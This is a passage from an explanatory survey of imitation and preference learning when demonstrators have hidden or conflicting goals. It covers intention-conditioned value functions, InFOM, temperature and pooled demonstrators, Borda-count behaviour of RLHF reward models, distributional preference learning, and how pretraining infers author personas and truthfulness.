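For example, an agent in a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right, starts in cell 4 and heads for cell 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value for cell 6 is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, because the agent reaches it after two steps. The value for cell 3 is zero, because the agent never visits it.

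Like the successor measure, this function covers any reward that depends on the state. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with three learned parts:

$$V(s, s_+, z) \approx \phi(s)^\top\, T(z)\, \psi(s_+)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(s_+)$ are vectors that describe the current state and the outcome, and $T(z)$ is a matrix that describes how pursuing $z$ leads from one to the other. To get the value of a new reward function $r$, we multiply each outcome by its reward and add them up:

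$$V_r^z(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top \Big( T(z) \sum_{s_+} r(s_+)\, \psi(s_+) \Big)$$

For a given task and intention, everything in the parentheses is a fixed list of weights. A learner can therefore use $\phi(s)$ as its features for a new task and fit only the weights. After pretraining, Ghosh and colleagues pass $\phi$ to the learner and discard the rest.

### One step, many possible goals

Training this function seems to require recordings of agents who pursued each intention, and the recordings don't show who pursued what. The method gets around this by testing each recorded step against goals chosen at random. It samples a step from $s$ to $s'$, an outcome $s_+$, and a goal state from anywhere in the dataset. The intention $z$ is to reach that goal state, so $r_z$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It then computes the step's *advantage*:

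$$A = r_z(s) + \gamma V(s', z, z) - V(s, z, z)$$

$V(s,z,z)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent that pursues $z$, measured by the reward for $z$ itself. The advantage is negative if the step leaves such an agent worse off than expected. The method then moves $V(s,s_+,z)$ toward $\mathbf{1}(s = s_+) + \gamma V(s',s_+,z)$, weighting the update by $\alpha$ if the advantage is zero or positive and by $1-\alpha$ if it is negative. Ghosh and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so a step that fits the intention counts nine times as much as one that doesn't.

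Suppose a recording shows someone stepping from cell 4 to cell 5 in the corridor, and an agent can stay at its goal once it gets there. If the goal is cell 7, the correct values are 7.29 at cell 4 and 8.1 at cell 5. The advantage is $0.9 \times 8.1 - 7.29 = 0$, so the step gets the full weight. If the goal is cell 3, the values are 9 and 8.1, so the advantage is $0.9 \times 8.1 - 9 = -1.71$ and the step gets the low weight. The advantage is zero for every goal from cell 5 to cell 10, so the method uses this one step to learn about all six of those goals.

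None of this shows what the person in the recording wanted. They may have been heading for cell 10 or pacing up and down. Their *actual intention* is the one that produced the recording, and mixture IRL uses Bayes' rule to estimate it. The goals' probabilities must add up to one, so one goal can become more likely only if others become less likely. The intention-conditioned value function instead describes *hypothetical intentions*, meaning what would happen if an agent pursued a given goal. Six goals can all get the full weight from the same step, even if nobody in the data ever had any of them. To infer the actual goal from these values, an observer would also need a prior probability for each goal and a rule for how demonstrators choose, such as soft-optimal choice.

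The method doesn't depend on the actual goal, which helps when learning how the world works. A video of someone walking to a shop also shows how to reach everything they pass on the way.

### Learning from video

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether these features help a learner that later gets a smaller dataset with actions and rewards. The first test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a million frames of unlabeled observations and 250,000 labeled steps. In one medium-sized maze, pretraining raised the score from 0.45 to 0.75, the same score as a learner with labels for all the data. In one large maze, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.32, while the learner with all the labels scored 0.42. Modeling only the average behavior in the dataset, instead of many intentions, lowered performance in the large mazes but not in the medium ones.

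The next test used videos of three stick-shaped agents with different bodies pushing three blocks into a goal zone. The learner controlled a gripper instead and had 10,000 labeled steps of its own. Of the methods compared, only the intention-based one learned features from the videos that led to good performance. A method that guesses the actions missing from the videos failed completely, presumably because a stick's movements don't correspond to actions the gripper can take.

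The researchers collected about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games, including a recording made by pointing a phone at a screen. The learner then had about 30 minutes of labeled play. The features made its final performance much better in three of the four games. The next-best method, which predicts the next frame, performed much worse.

These results are good evidence that modeling many hypothetical intentions produces useful features. The method never estimates the aims of the YouTube players, so the results provide no evidence about those aims.

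The missing actions also cause an *optimism bias* in environments with chance events, because the method judges each step by how it turned out. Suppose people buy a lottery ticket that wins one time in ten, and the intention is to win. A win has a positive advantage and gets a weight of 0.9, while a loss gets 0.1. Wins are nine times rarer than losses but count nine times as much, so the method estimates the chance of winning at 50%. If the data included the action of buying a ticket, a learner could average over its outcomes before judging it. Ghosh and colleagues found that the bias was not a major problem in their experiments, and mention more complicated methods that correct it. The bias could matter more for videos of people, especially if people mostly post their successes.

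### Inferring intentions from neighboring steps

*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (Zheng, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces InFOM, a method that treats users' intentions as a hidden variable in datasets that many users produced while doing different tasks. The data must include actions but need not include rewards.

One network, the *encoder*, looks at the next state and action in a recording, $(s',a')$, and produces a code $z$ of 128 or 512 numbers. A second network uses the current state, the current action and the code to predict a future state $s_f$. Both train together to maximize

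$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(s',a')}\big[\log q(s_f \mid s,a,z)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(e(s',a'),\, p(z)\big)$$

Here $e(s',a')$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, and $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards codes that help predict where the trajectory will lead. The second penalizes the encoder when its distribution differs from $p(z)$, a standard bell curve. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ reduces how much information the code can carry about the recording.

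InFOM assumes that neighboring steps share the same intention. One reason is that the encoder can then infer the intention from the next step while the other network makes its prediction from the current one. Zheng and colleagues consider this important for avoiding overfitting. The assumption also makes it possible to learn about the distant future from single steps:

$$p(s_f \mid s,a,z) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta_s(s_f) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[p(s_f \mid s',a',z)\right]$$

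Here $\delta_s$ puts all its probability on the current state, and $p$ gives the discounted share of time that the agent will spend in each state. The equation builds the prediction at one step from the prediction at the next, which works only if $z$ is the same on both sides. If someone walking to a shop turned home between the two steps, the equation would attribute the route home to the intention of shopping. Because each update needs only two neighboring steps, the model can join parts of different recordings that pass through the same place.

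InFOM makes these predictions with *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a realistic sample through a series of small changes. Given a task with rewards, InFOM draws 16 possible future states for an action and a code, averages their rewards, and scales the average to estimate the action's value. It then favors the codes with the highest values, a softened form of generalized policy improvement.

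At this stage, InFOM also draws intention codes at random from $p(z)$ instead of inferring them from a recording, so each code describes how someone might behave. Using inferred codes changed performance by only 7%.

Across 40 simulated robot tasks, Zheng and colleagues report that their method, InFOM, achieved a median improvement of 1.8 times in returns over earlier pretraining methods and a 36% higher success rate. The largest gains came on a robot arm that received a reward only near its target. InFOM scored about 743 out of 1,000 on one of the four arm tasks, while the best alternative scored no more than 79 on any of them. InFOM did worse than the best alternative at making a running robot walk forward, scoring 255 to its 447.

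Better returns don't show that the codes represent users' intentions. Many of the pretraining recordings came from algorithms that seek novelty, and most of the others came from a noisy expert policy, so much of the data didn't come from users with different tasks. Replacing the continuous code with a choice among 256 separate codes lowered the success rate on object-handling tasks by 78%. If the code worked like a label for one of a few goals, this restriction should have lowered the success rate less.

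The encoder's input is also very limited. Two taxi drivers in the same place who take the same action get the same distribution of codes, even if only one of them is about to avoid the toll. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of steps may not capture the intention behind a whole trajectory. The next state also partly reflects luck, so in a random environment the code could record that a gamble succeeded. Favoring the most valuable codes would then favor lucky outcomes, which is another source of the optimism bias.

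### Removing the intention code

In *Occupancy Modeling via Drifting*, Uhrich, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) reran InFOM with and without its intention code, and did the same with their own version, which replaces flow matching with a network that produces each future state in a single pass. The table shows average returns over four tasks for each robot (higher is better).

| Simulated robot | InFOM | InFOM without code | Single-pass version | Single-pass version without code |
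|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 305 | 296 | 331 | 266 |
| Walker | 364 | 466 | 474 | 390 |
| Quadruped | 458 | 443 | 592 | 682 |
| Jaco arm | 175 | 153 | 201 | 161 |
| Average | 326 | 340 | 400 | 375 |

The code helped on some robots and hurt on others. Zheng and colleagues had found that removing it made InFOM much worse, but they tested this on only two tasks. One was the quadruped's jump, where the code also raised the score in the rerun, from 481 to 561 points, but the benefit did not extend to the walker.

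In another test, the researchers varied the weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 in a single-pass model otherwise like InFOM. Returns rose with the weight on every robot, so performance improved as the code carried less information about the recording. Uhrich and colleagues suggest that such a code may carry almost no information, but they did not examine what it encoded.

This strongly suggests that InFOM's results on these robots don't depend on discovering intentions. It is weak evidence about data from people, because a single exploration algorithm collected all the recordings in these tests, and there may have been few distinct intentions to discover.

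### Checking what a code means

The three methods differ in what they need and in how someone could find out what their codes represent.

| | InfoGAIL | Intention-conditioned value functions | InFOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | States and actions | States only | Neighboring states and actions |
| Other requirements | A simulator, and the number and frequency of codes | A set of intentions to model | A dataset with rewards for each new task |
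| What the code stands for | The difference in behavior that is easiest to recognize | Reaching a state chosen from the data | Whatever in the next step helps predict later states |
| How to check it | Set the code and watch the policy | Look at the chosen state | Compare codes with known labels, or sample the futures they predict |

InfoGAIL's codes are the easiest to test by experiment, since switching the code visibly makes the car change lanes. This test shows which behavior goes with a code, but not the reason for that behavior. In intention-conditioned value functions, the meaning of $z$ is known from the start, but the model provides no estimate of the demonstrator's goal to check.

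Zheng and colleagues checked InFOM by plotting its codes in two dimensions as a robot arm moved a block. The codes formed clear clusters for picking up the block and putting it down, which they treat as the underlying intentions. But both are stages of moving one block, so the codes may reflect the stage of the task instead. A more demanding check would use recordings with known goals, hide those goals during training, and include different ways of reaching the same goal. For example, the code should stay the same whichever way Reacher bends its elbow to touch a given target.

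Some newer work uses "intention" more narrowly. In *InJePA* (2026), a system for visual navigation, an intention is a proposed next state, and the next recorded observation serves as the training example. *INTACT* (2026) similarly learns which action brings about a requested change. Anyone can check such intentions against the recording, but they cover only the next movement and don't explain why the demonstrator made it.

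*Act with Intent* (2026) instead uses a teacher model to describe in words the intent behind short segments of robot demonstrations, which last about 1.6 seconds in one setup. A person can compare each description with the video. However, the teacher model also receives the task instruction, so this method depends on a goal label that most mixed data lacks.

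## What happens when conflicting goals are pooled

Separating goals requires labels, long records or strong assumptions, and many learners instead treat everybody's data as if one demonstrator had produced it. This can work very well when the demonstrators want the same thing and make different mistakes. When they want different things, the learner learns either the most common goal or some compromise, and seemingly minor technical details often determine which.

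### When everyone wants the same thing

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and the majority is right 70% of the time.

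A behavioral clone of the judges doesn't take this vote automatically. If two judges say yes and one says no, the clone answers yes with probability 2/3, so over many questions it is right only 70% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *Transcendence* that a clone that perfectly matches the average behavior of its demonstrators can't outscore the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

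Lowering the temperature at which the clone picks its answers produces the vote. If $p(y)$ is the learned probability of answer $y$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most common answer, the one that would win a vote among the demonstrators.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where players differ in skill but all want to win. They trained small language models to continue transcripts of online games, without giving them the rules or the position on the board. The three models learned from games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at about 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. The average gain per move was only about two percentage points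 in the chance of winning, but in some positions it was over five. This suggests that the models improved mainly by avoiding blunders. A weak player may play reasonably until one bad mistake, and other players rarely make the same mistake in the same position.

The third model did not exceed its cap of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data weren't diverse enough, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose. Three datasets are weak evidence, but the theory also requires some diversity, because the most common move can beat the best player's choice only if the players' errors are spread over different moves. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from combining different players, since Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low temperature can remove the random errors of a single player.

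A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025), controlled the errors directly by simulating experts who write about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

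Voting fails when most people share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if experts write more often about what they know, because the most common answer on each topic then comes from people who understand it. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. The same mechanism is less welcome for goals, because the people who write most about a topic determine which goal the model pursues there.

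Pooling can hurt performance even when the actors share a goal. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a chess model on the games of ten grandmasters. They then joined the five strongest copies with a network that selects which two to use at each point. The combination beat a single model trained on all the grandmasters' games. It also beat combinations whose copies had learned from random portions of the same games, so separating the players helped more than just having several copies. However, the scores reflect both strategy and how often a model makes illegal moves, which forfeit the game. The individual copies forfeited roughly 13–22% of their games this way. The method also needs labels identifying the players for training.

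### When there is no shared right answer

All of these results use the same reward function to score every demonstrator. If 60% of the demonstrators want to go left and 40% want to go right, the minority has a different goal, which a vote would wrongly treat as an error. A model sampled at a temperature of 1 goes right 40% of the time, in proportion to the minority's size. At 0.5 that share falls to 31%, and at 0.1 it falls to 2%. At 0.001, the setting that worked well in chess, the model would in practice never go right.

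A low temperature would keep the forgetful clone at the three forks from switching between routes, but only by making it always follow the larger group. A low temperature can even produce behavior that serves nobody. For example, suppose three shoppers walk down a street with three shops, and each visits a different shop and walks past the other two. At each shop, two of the three shoppers walk past, so a clone that sees only the shop in front of it and always takes the most common action walks past all three.

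*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models that imitate the survey answers of demographic groups, found a similar collapse. At low temperatures, the answers to several questions converged on one option. Higher temperatures restored much of the variety but produced more invalid answers, so the study used a temperature of 0.9. No temperature removes errors while preserving disagreement, because the formula depends only on how common an answer is, not on why people gave it.

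### Fitting one reward to people who disagree

Companies that train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers face the same problem. In this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a *reward model* learns to predict the choices of these people, known as annotators. Further training then pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. The usual reward model assigns each answer a number $r$ and assumes that

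$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

This is the soft-optimal choice rule with two options and a temperature of 1. A single function $r$ has to account for every annotator.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but isn't available to the reward model, such as who made the comparison or which instructions they followed. The example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model therefore learns to rank information about the grants low, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

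A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons from annotators with conflicting goals ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. In the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed one, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate increases with the reward, so answers with higher observed win rates get higher rewards.

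The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any value. Real reward models are more restricted, which can make matters worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

### An example with three answers

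Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table compares their choices with the predictions of the reward that fits them best when all pairs are equally common.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

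A's average win rate is 0.6, B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and C's is 0.2. B therefore gets the highest reward, and the model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most prefer A. Every pairwise prediction is wrong, even though each answer's average win rate is the same in both columns, as the proof requires.

Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. C changes the result even though it is nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The result also depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common, A wins when C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison, and B wins when C makes up more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) stress in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that more data doesn't remove this dependence. In language model training, C's share may reflect how many paraphrases of C the model generated,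 which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences.

Preparing the data differently can also change which answer ranks first. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which puts A first.

B could still be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people, which can be good for a group that has to share one answer, but it can also favor bland answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win by Borda count, although long and short ones each have a higher average reward.

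Comparisons alone can't identify the answer with the highest average reward. B has the higher average if the 60% only slightly prefer A while the 40% hate it, but A does if the 60% love it and the 40% hardly care, and both populations can make exactly the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from this kind of data. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences would have helped the low-income students but could be dangerous when the strongest preferences are extreme.

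The next stage of RLHF can amplify the ranking the reward model has learned. In the standard version, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. If A, B and C start out equally likely, B's probability is 51% when $\beta$ is 1 and over 95% when it is 10. Raising $\beta$ has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it favors the Borda winner instead of the most popular first choice.

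### What a split vote can mean

A developer needs to know whether disagreement is real before deciding how to handle it. One choice per person, as in the earlier example, can't distinguish a divided population from one that chooses at random. Annotators may also all consider the answers equally good but have no way to say so. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't reveal this indifference either.

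Letting people abstain on a questionnaire shows how many have no preference, and asking the same person about the same pair twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences.

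### Three remedies and the data they need

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no information about the annotators. It predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

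where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large $s$ marks an answer whose reward seems to depend on hidden context.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without giving the reward models information about which criterion each annotator had used. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when ranking answers by their average reward, but only 13.4% when ranking them by the bottom 1% of their predicted range. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2%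 for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train chatbots on these reward models.

The improvement came from deciding to be cautious, since the predicted ranges alone made the results worse. That decision also changes the ranking of the three answers above. A distributional model can fit those comparisons almost perfectly by giving A a slightly higher average than B and a much wider range. Ranking by average then puts A first. The cautious rule ranks by the bottom of the range, which puts B first and A last and in effect gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least.

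Another remedy gives each annotator a latent variable, like the preference weights in the model with shared reward features described earlier. This requires identity labels, which record who made each comparison, and a few comparisons from every new user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also covers a simpler approach in which annotators differ only in how consistently they follow one shared reward. This approach can't represent people with opposite goals because it treats every disagreement as carelessness. Identity labels still help when one answer has to serve everyone. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same person to move training closer to the average reward.

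Halpern and colleagues warn that personal rewards also carry risks, because adapting to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

Instead of fitting one reward function for everyone or one for each person, developers can fit one for each group. They usually group annotators by demographics, which requires personal data, or by similar choices, which requires several comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe a newer method that needs neither. It fits a small set of reward functions so that the share of functions ranking one response above another matches the share of annotators who preferred that response.

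Matching the percentage of people who prefer each answer in a pair preserves the disagreement, but it doesn't necessarily identify the real groups. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another is split evenly between A, C, B and B, C, A. Every pair of answers splits 50/50 in both populations, yet the obvious compromise is B in the first and C in the second, because that answer is everyone's second choice. Asking people to pick the best of all three answers would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would pick B. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result for a standard model of choice, in which pairwise comparisons can't reveal how people's liking for one answer relates to their liking for another.

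A developer with several reward functions still has to decide how to use them. The system could show several answers, choose the one that suits the current user, sample among them, or write a consensus statement. This step can pool conflicting goals again. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries by every language model it tested were less representative of people who said their opinions differed from those of most Americans.

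### Whose interests count

Data can show how many people prefer A to B. With the right questionnaire, it can also show whether their disagreement lasts and, under some assumptions, which groups they form. Whether to choose A or B for everyone is a different kind of question, because someone could know all the rankings in the example and still have to decide between the majority's favorite and the answer nobody ranks last.

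The same weighted average of rewards can represent uncertainty about one person's goal or disagreement among many people. The learner of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues averages rewards weighted by the posterior. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would represent uncertainty about which goal the person it serves has, and watching that person longer would move one weight toward 1. In a population where 60% want one thing and 40% another, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however much data arrives. Using them to average rewards is a judgment that each person should count equally. It also requires a common scale for different people's rewards, which their behavior can't provide.

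Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to combine annotators' judgments depends on why they were asked. If they are standing in for the designers, disagreement is mostly error and a majority vote makes sense. If they are providing evidence, the method depends on the question. A majority vote can still be reasonable when the question is whether a statement is true, as with the three judges. When the question is what a community finds offensive, the percentages are the answer, and a vote would discard them.

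Annotators may also have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. If so, they need to be a representative sample, and the voting rule has to be fair to those who lose. Coyne mentions majority rule as the usual starting point, partly because people who lose one vote can win others. This defense is weaker if the same 40% lose every time. Coyne recommends treating different aspects of an answer separately, so that a developer could use a vote to settle whether a claim is accurate without also using it to settle what everyone should value.

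## How predicting text teaches a model about authors

Before any annotator compares two answers, a language model has already learned from text written by people with even more conflicting goals. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The text includes news, novels, advertisements, forum arguments and hoaxes, and it rarely records why anyone wrote it.

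In imitation learning terms, a document is a trajectory and its author is the demonstrator. The text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and the author's motive is the missing goal label. Pretraining maximizes the probability of the words people wrote, so it is behavioral cloning on a very large scale. The chess transcripts in the previous section are a literal example, since each one is both a text and a record of moves.

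A language model predicts each word from the text before it, so it resembles the clone that remembered its first turn at the three forks. If the opening of a document shows what kind of author wrote it, a model that uses this evidence will predict the rest of the document better. Training therefore favors learning about authors, even though no label identifies them.

### From motives to words

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes how text comes about in three steps. An author has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$. Given these, the author forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and then puts the intention into words $U$:

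$$(B,D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B,D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

For example, a diner believes that a restaurant is overpriced and wants to spare others the expense. The diner intends to say that the meal wasn't worth the price, and writes "Save your money." Only the written words leave a record. A language model learns approximately how often each text occurs across all authors and motives.

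Even so, predicting the next word can depend on what the author believes. Andreas imagines a text that is about to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few authors believe this, but a plausible continuation has to fit the other beliefs of an author who does.

A formula makes this precise. Let $a$ stand for a kind of author and $x_{<t}$ for the text before word $t$. The probability of the next word is

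$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a), \qquad p(a \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(a)\, p(x_{<t} \mid a)$$

The model's prediction is an average of what each kind of author would write next, weighted by the posterior probability of that kind of author. The posterior follows the same rule as the E-step in mixture IRL, with words in place of actions. Mixture IRL then fits a reward function to each group, but pretraining fits only word probabilities.

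*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) uses similar reasoning to explain why models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. To continue a coherent document, a model must infer the hidden concept that runs through it. The model can use the same inference to find the concept that the examples share.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

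Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, without identifying the author.

Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and an article opens with a statement from A's set. An A-type author would always open this way, an O-type author would half the time, and a B-type author never would. The posterior is then 2/3 for an A-type author and 1/3 for an O-type author. The probability that the next statement also comes from A's set is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, and it rises to 98.5% after five such statements in a row. A model that ignored the author would assign a probability of 50% throughout.

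Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and sampled new ones from it. Of the samples, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the true shares of one third each. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, identified the author type at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token was one statement and the sets were as in the example, this was close to the best possible accuracy. In one in 16 articles by O-type authors, the first five statements all come from the same set, so they don't reveal that the author is O-type.

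To test whether the network used this information, Andreas started it from its average internal state on A-type articles. It then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise, although it had not been trained to be controlled this way. The network as a whole has no coherent set of beliefs, since one sample can contradict the next, but Andreas claims that it can imitate an author who has one.

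### Evidence from real text

Product reviews resemble the encyclopedia, because reviewers disagree about the same product but each review usually expresses one opinion. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews roughly one character at a time, without giving it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This *sentiment neuron* alone classified movie reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units.

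The unit also affected the text the network generated. The network produced praise when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive value and complaints when they fixed it at its negative value, although some complaints included a cheerful sentence. Other units also store sentiment, since removing this one hardly affects a classifier that can use the rest. The network learned about this attitude by predicting characters, without any labels that recorded it.

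Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the formula itself on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with further training as a chatbot. They showed it up to 128 answers by a character with a particular *persona*, meaning a cluster of beliefs, aims and style that a model can reproduce as one kind of author or character. One persona was a narcissist, for example. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. With only two possibilities, persona $c$ or anything else $c'$, Bayes' rule for the examples $x$ becomes

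$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the examples. The researchers also *steered* the model, adding a vector to its internal activity as it ran, and represented this as a change in the prior. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data held back from the fit.

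However, the fit needed one adjustment, which gives each further example less weight than the one before. Under Bayes' rule, independent examples of the same kind would on average count equally. The model's behavior therefore resembled Bayesian updating, except that it increasingly discounted repeated evidence.

### Truthful authors as a group

Truthfulness is harder to learn from text alone than the sentiment of a review. No author is right about everything, and a model can't check what it reads against the world during pretraining. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that authors who tend to be truthful also share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so a model can learn them as one persona (the *persona hypothesis*). If a new text has the same features, the model can then predict truthful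 statements even on a topic that the author has not written about before.

To test it, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. A linear probe predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that allows for the larger number of untruthful answers, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Because Alpaca had not yet written anything, the signal probably came from the question's style or from a false assumption in it.

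Joshi and colleagues then *fine-tuned* Alpaca, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated test questions from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. Since the training questions contained no facts that would answer the test questions, they conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a persona the model already had.

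Some of the improvement may come from a simpler habit of answering "no". Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training clearly lowered it, to 31%.

Their synthetic experiment more directly tests what the training data must contain. Simulated authors write equations with four invented operators. Each operator has two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, an author who applies it to 3 and 2 gets 5 with the true meaning and 1 with the false one.

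In one version of the data, two authors are usually truthful about all four operators and a third is usually untruthful about all of them. In the other version, each of these three authors is truthful about two operators and untruthful about the other two. Both versions also include an author who is truthful about three operators and never uses the fourth.

The researchers then asked a small network trained on each version to predict this author's answers for the fourth operator. The network trained on consistent authors predicted true answers. The one trained on inconsistent authors tended to predict false answers, because the most similar author in its data was untruthful about that operator. Both versions contained true answers for every operator, but truthfulness carried over to a new operator only when the same authors were truthful about every operator.

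Because the researchers assigned the true meanings at random, the experiment shows that a network can extend a group's habits whether or not the group is right. It should extend the habits of a consistently mistaken group just as well. The experiment was easier than real pretraining because each equation had a label identifying its author.

Probes detected both the true and the false answer in the network just before it responded, whichever kind of author it was imitating. One would expect this if the network computes what different authors would say and then selects among the answers. Such a mechanism might also explain why a little fine-tuning can change truthfulness so much, since the model would only need to change how it selects.

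### Truth without a shared style

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that truthful authors need not share a style. Their toy sequences each contain two claims, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Either both claims are correct or both have random answers, and the wording is the same in either case. Knowing whether the first claim is correct makes the second easier to predict.

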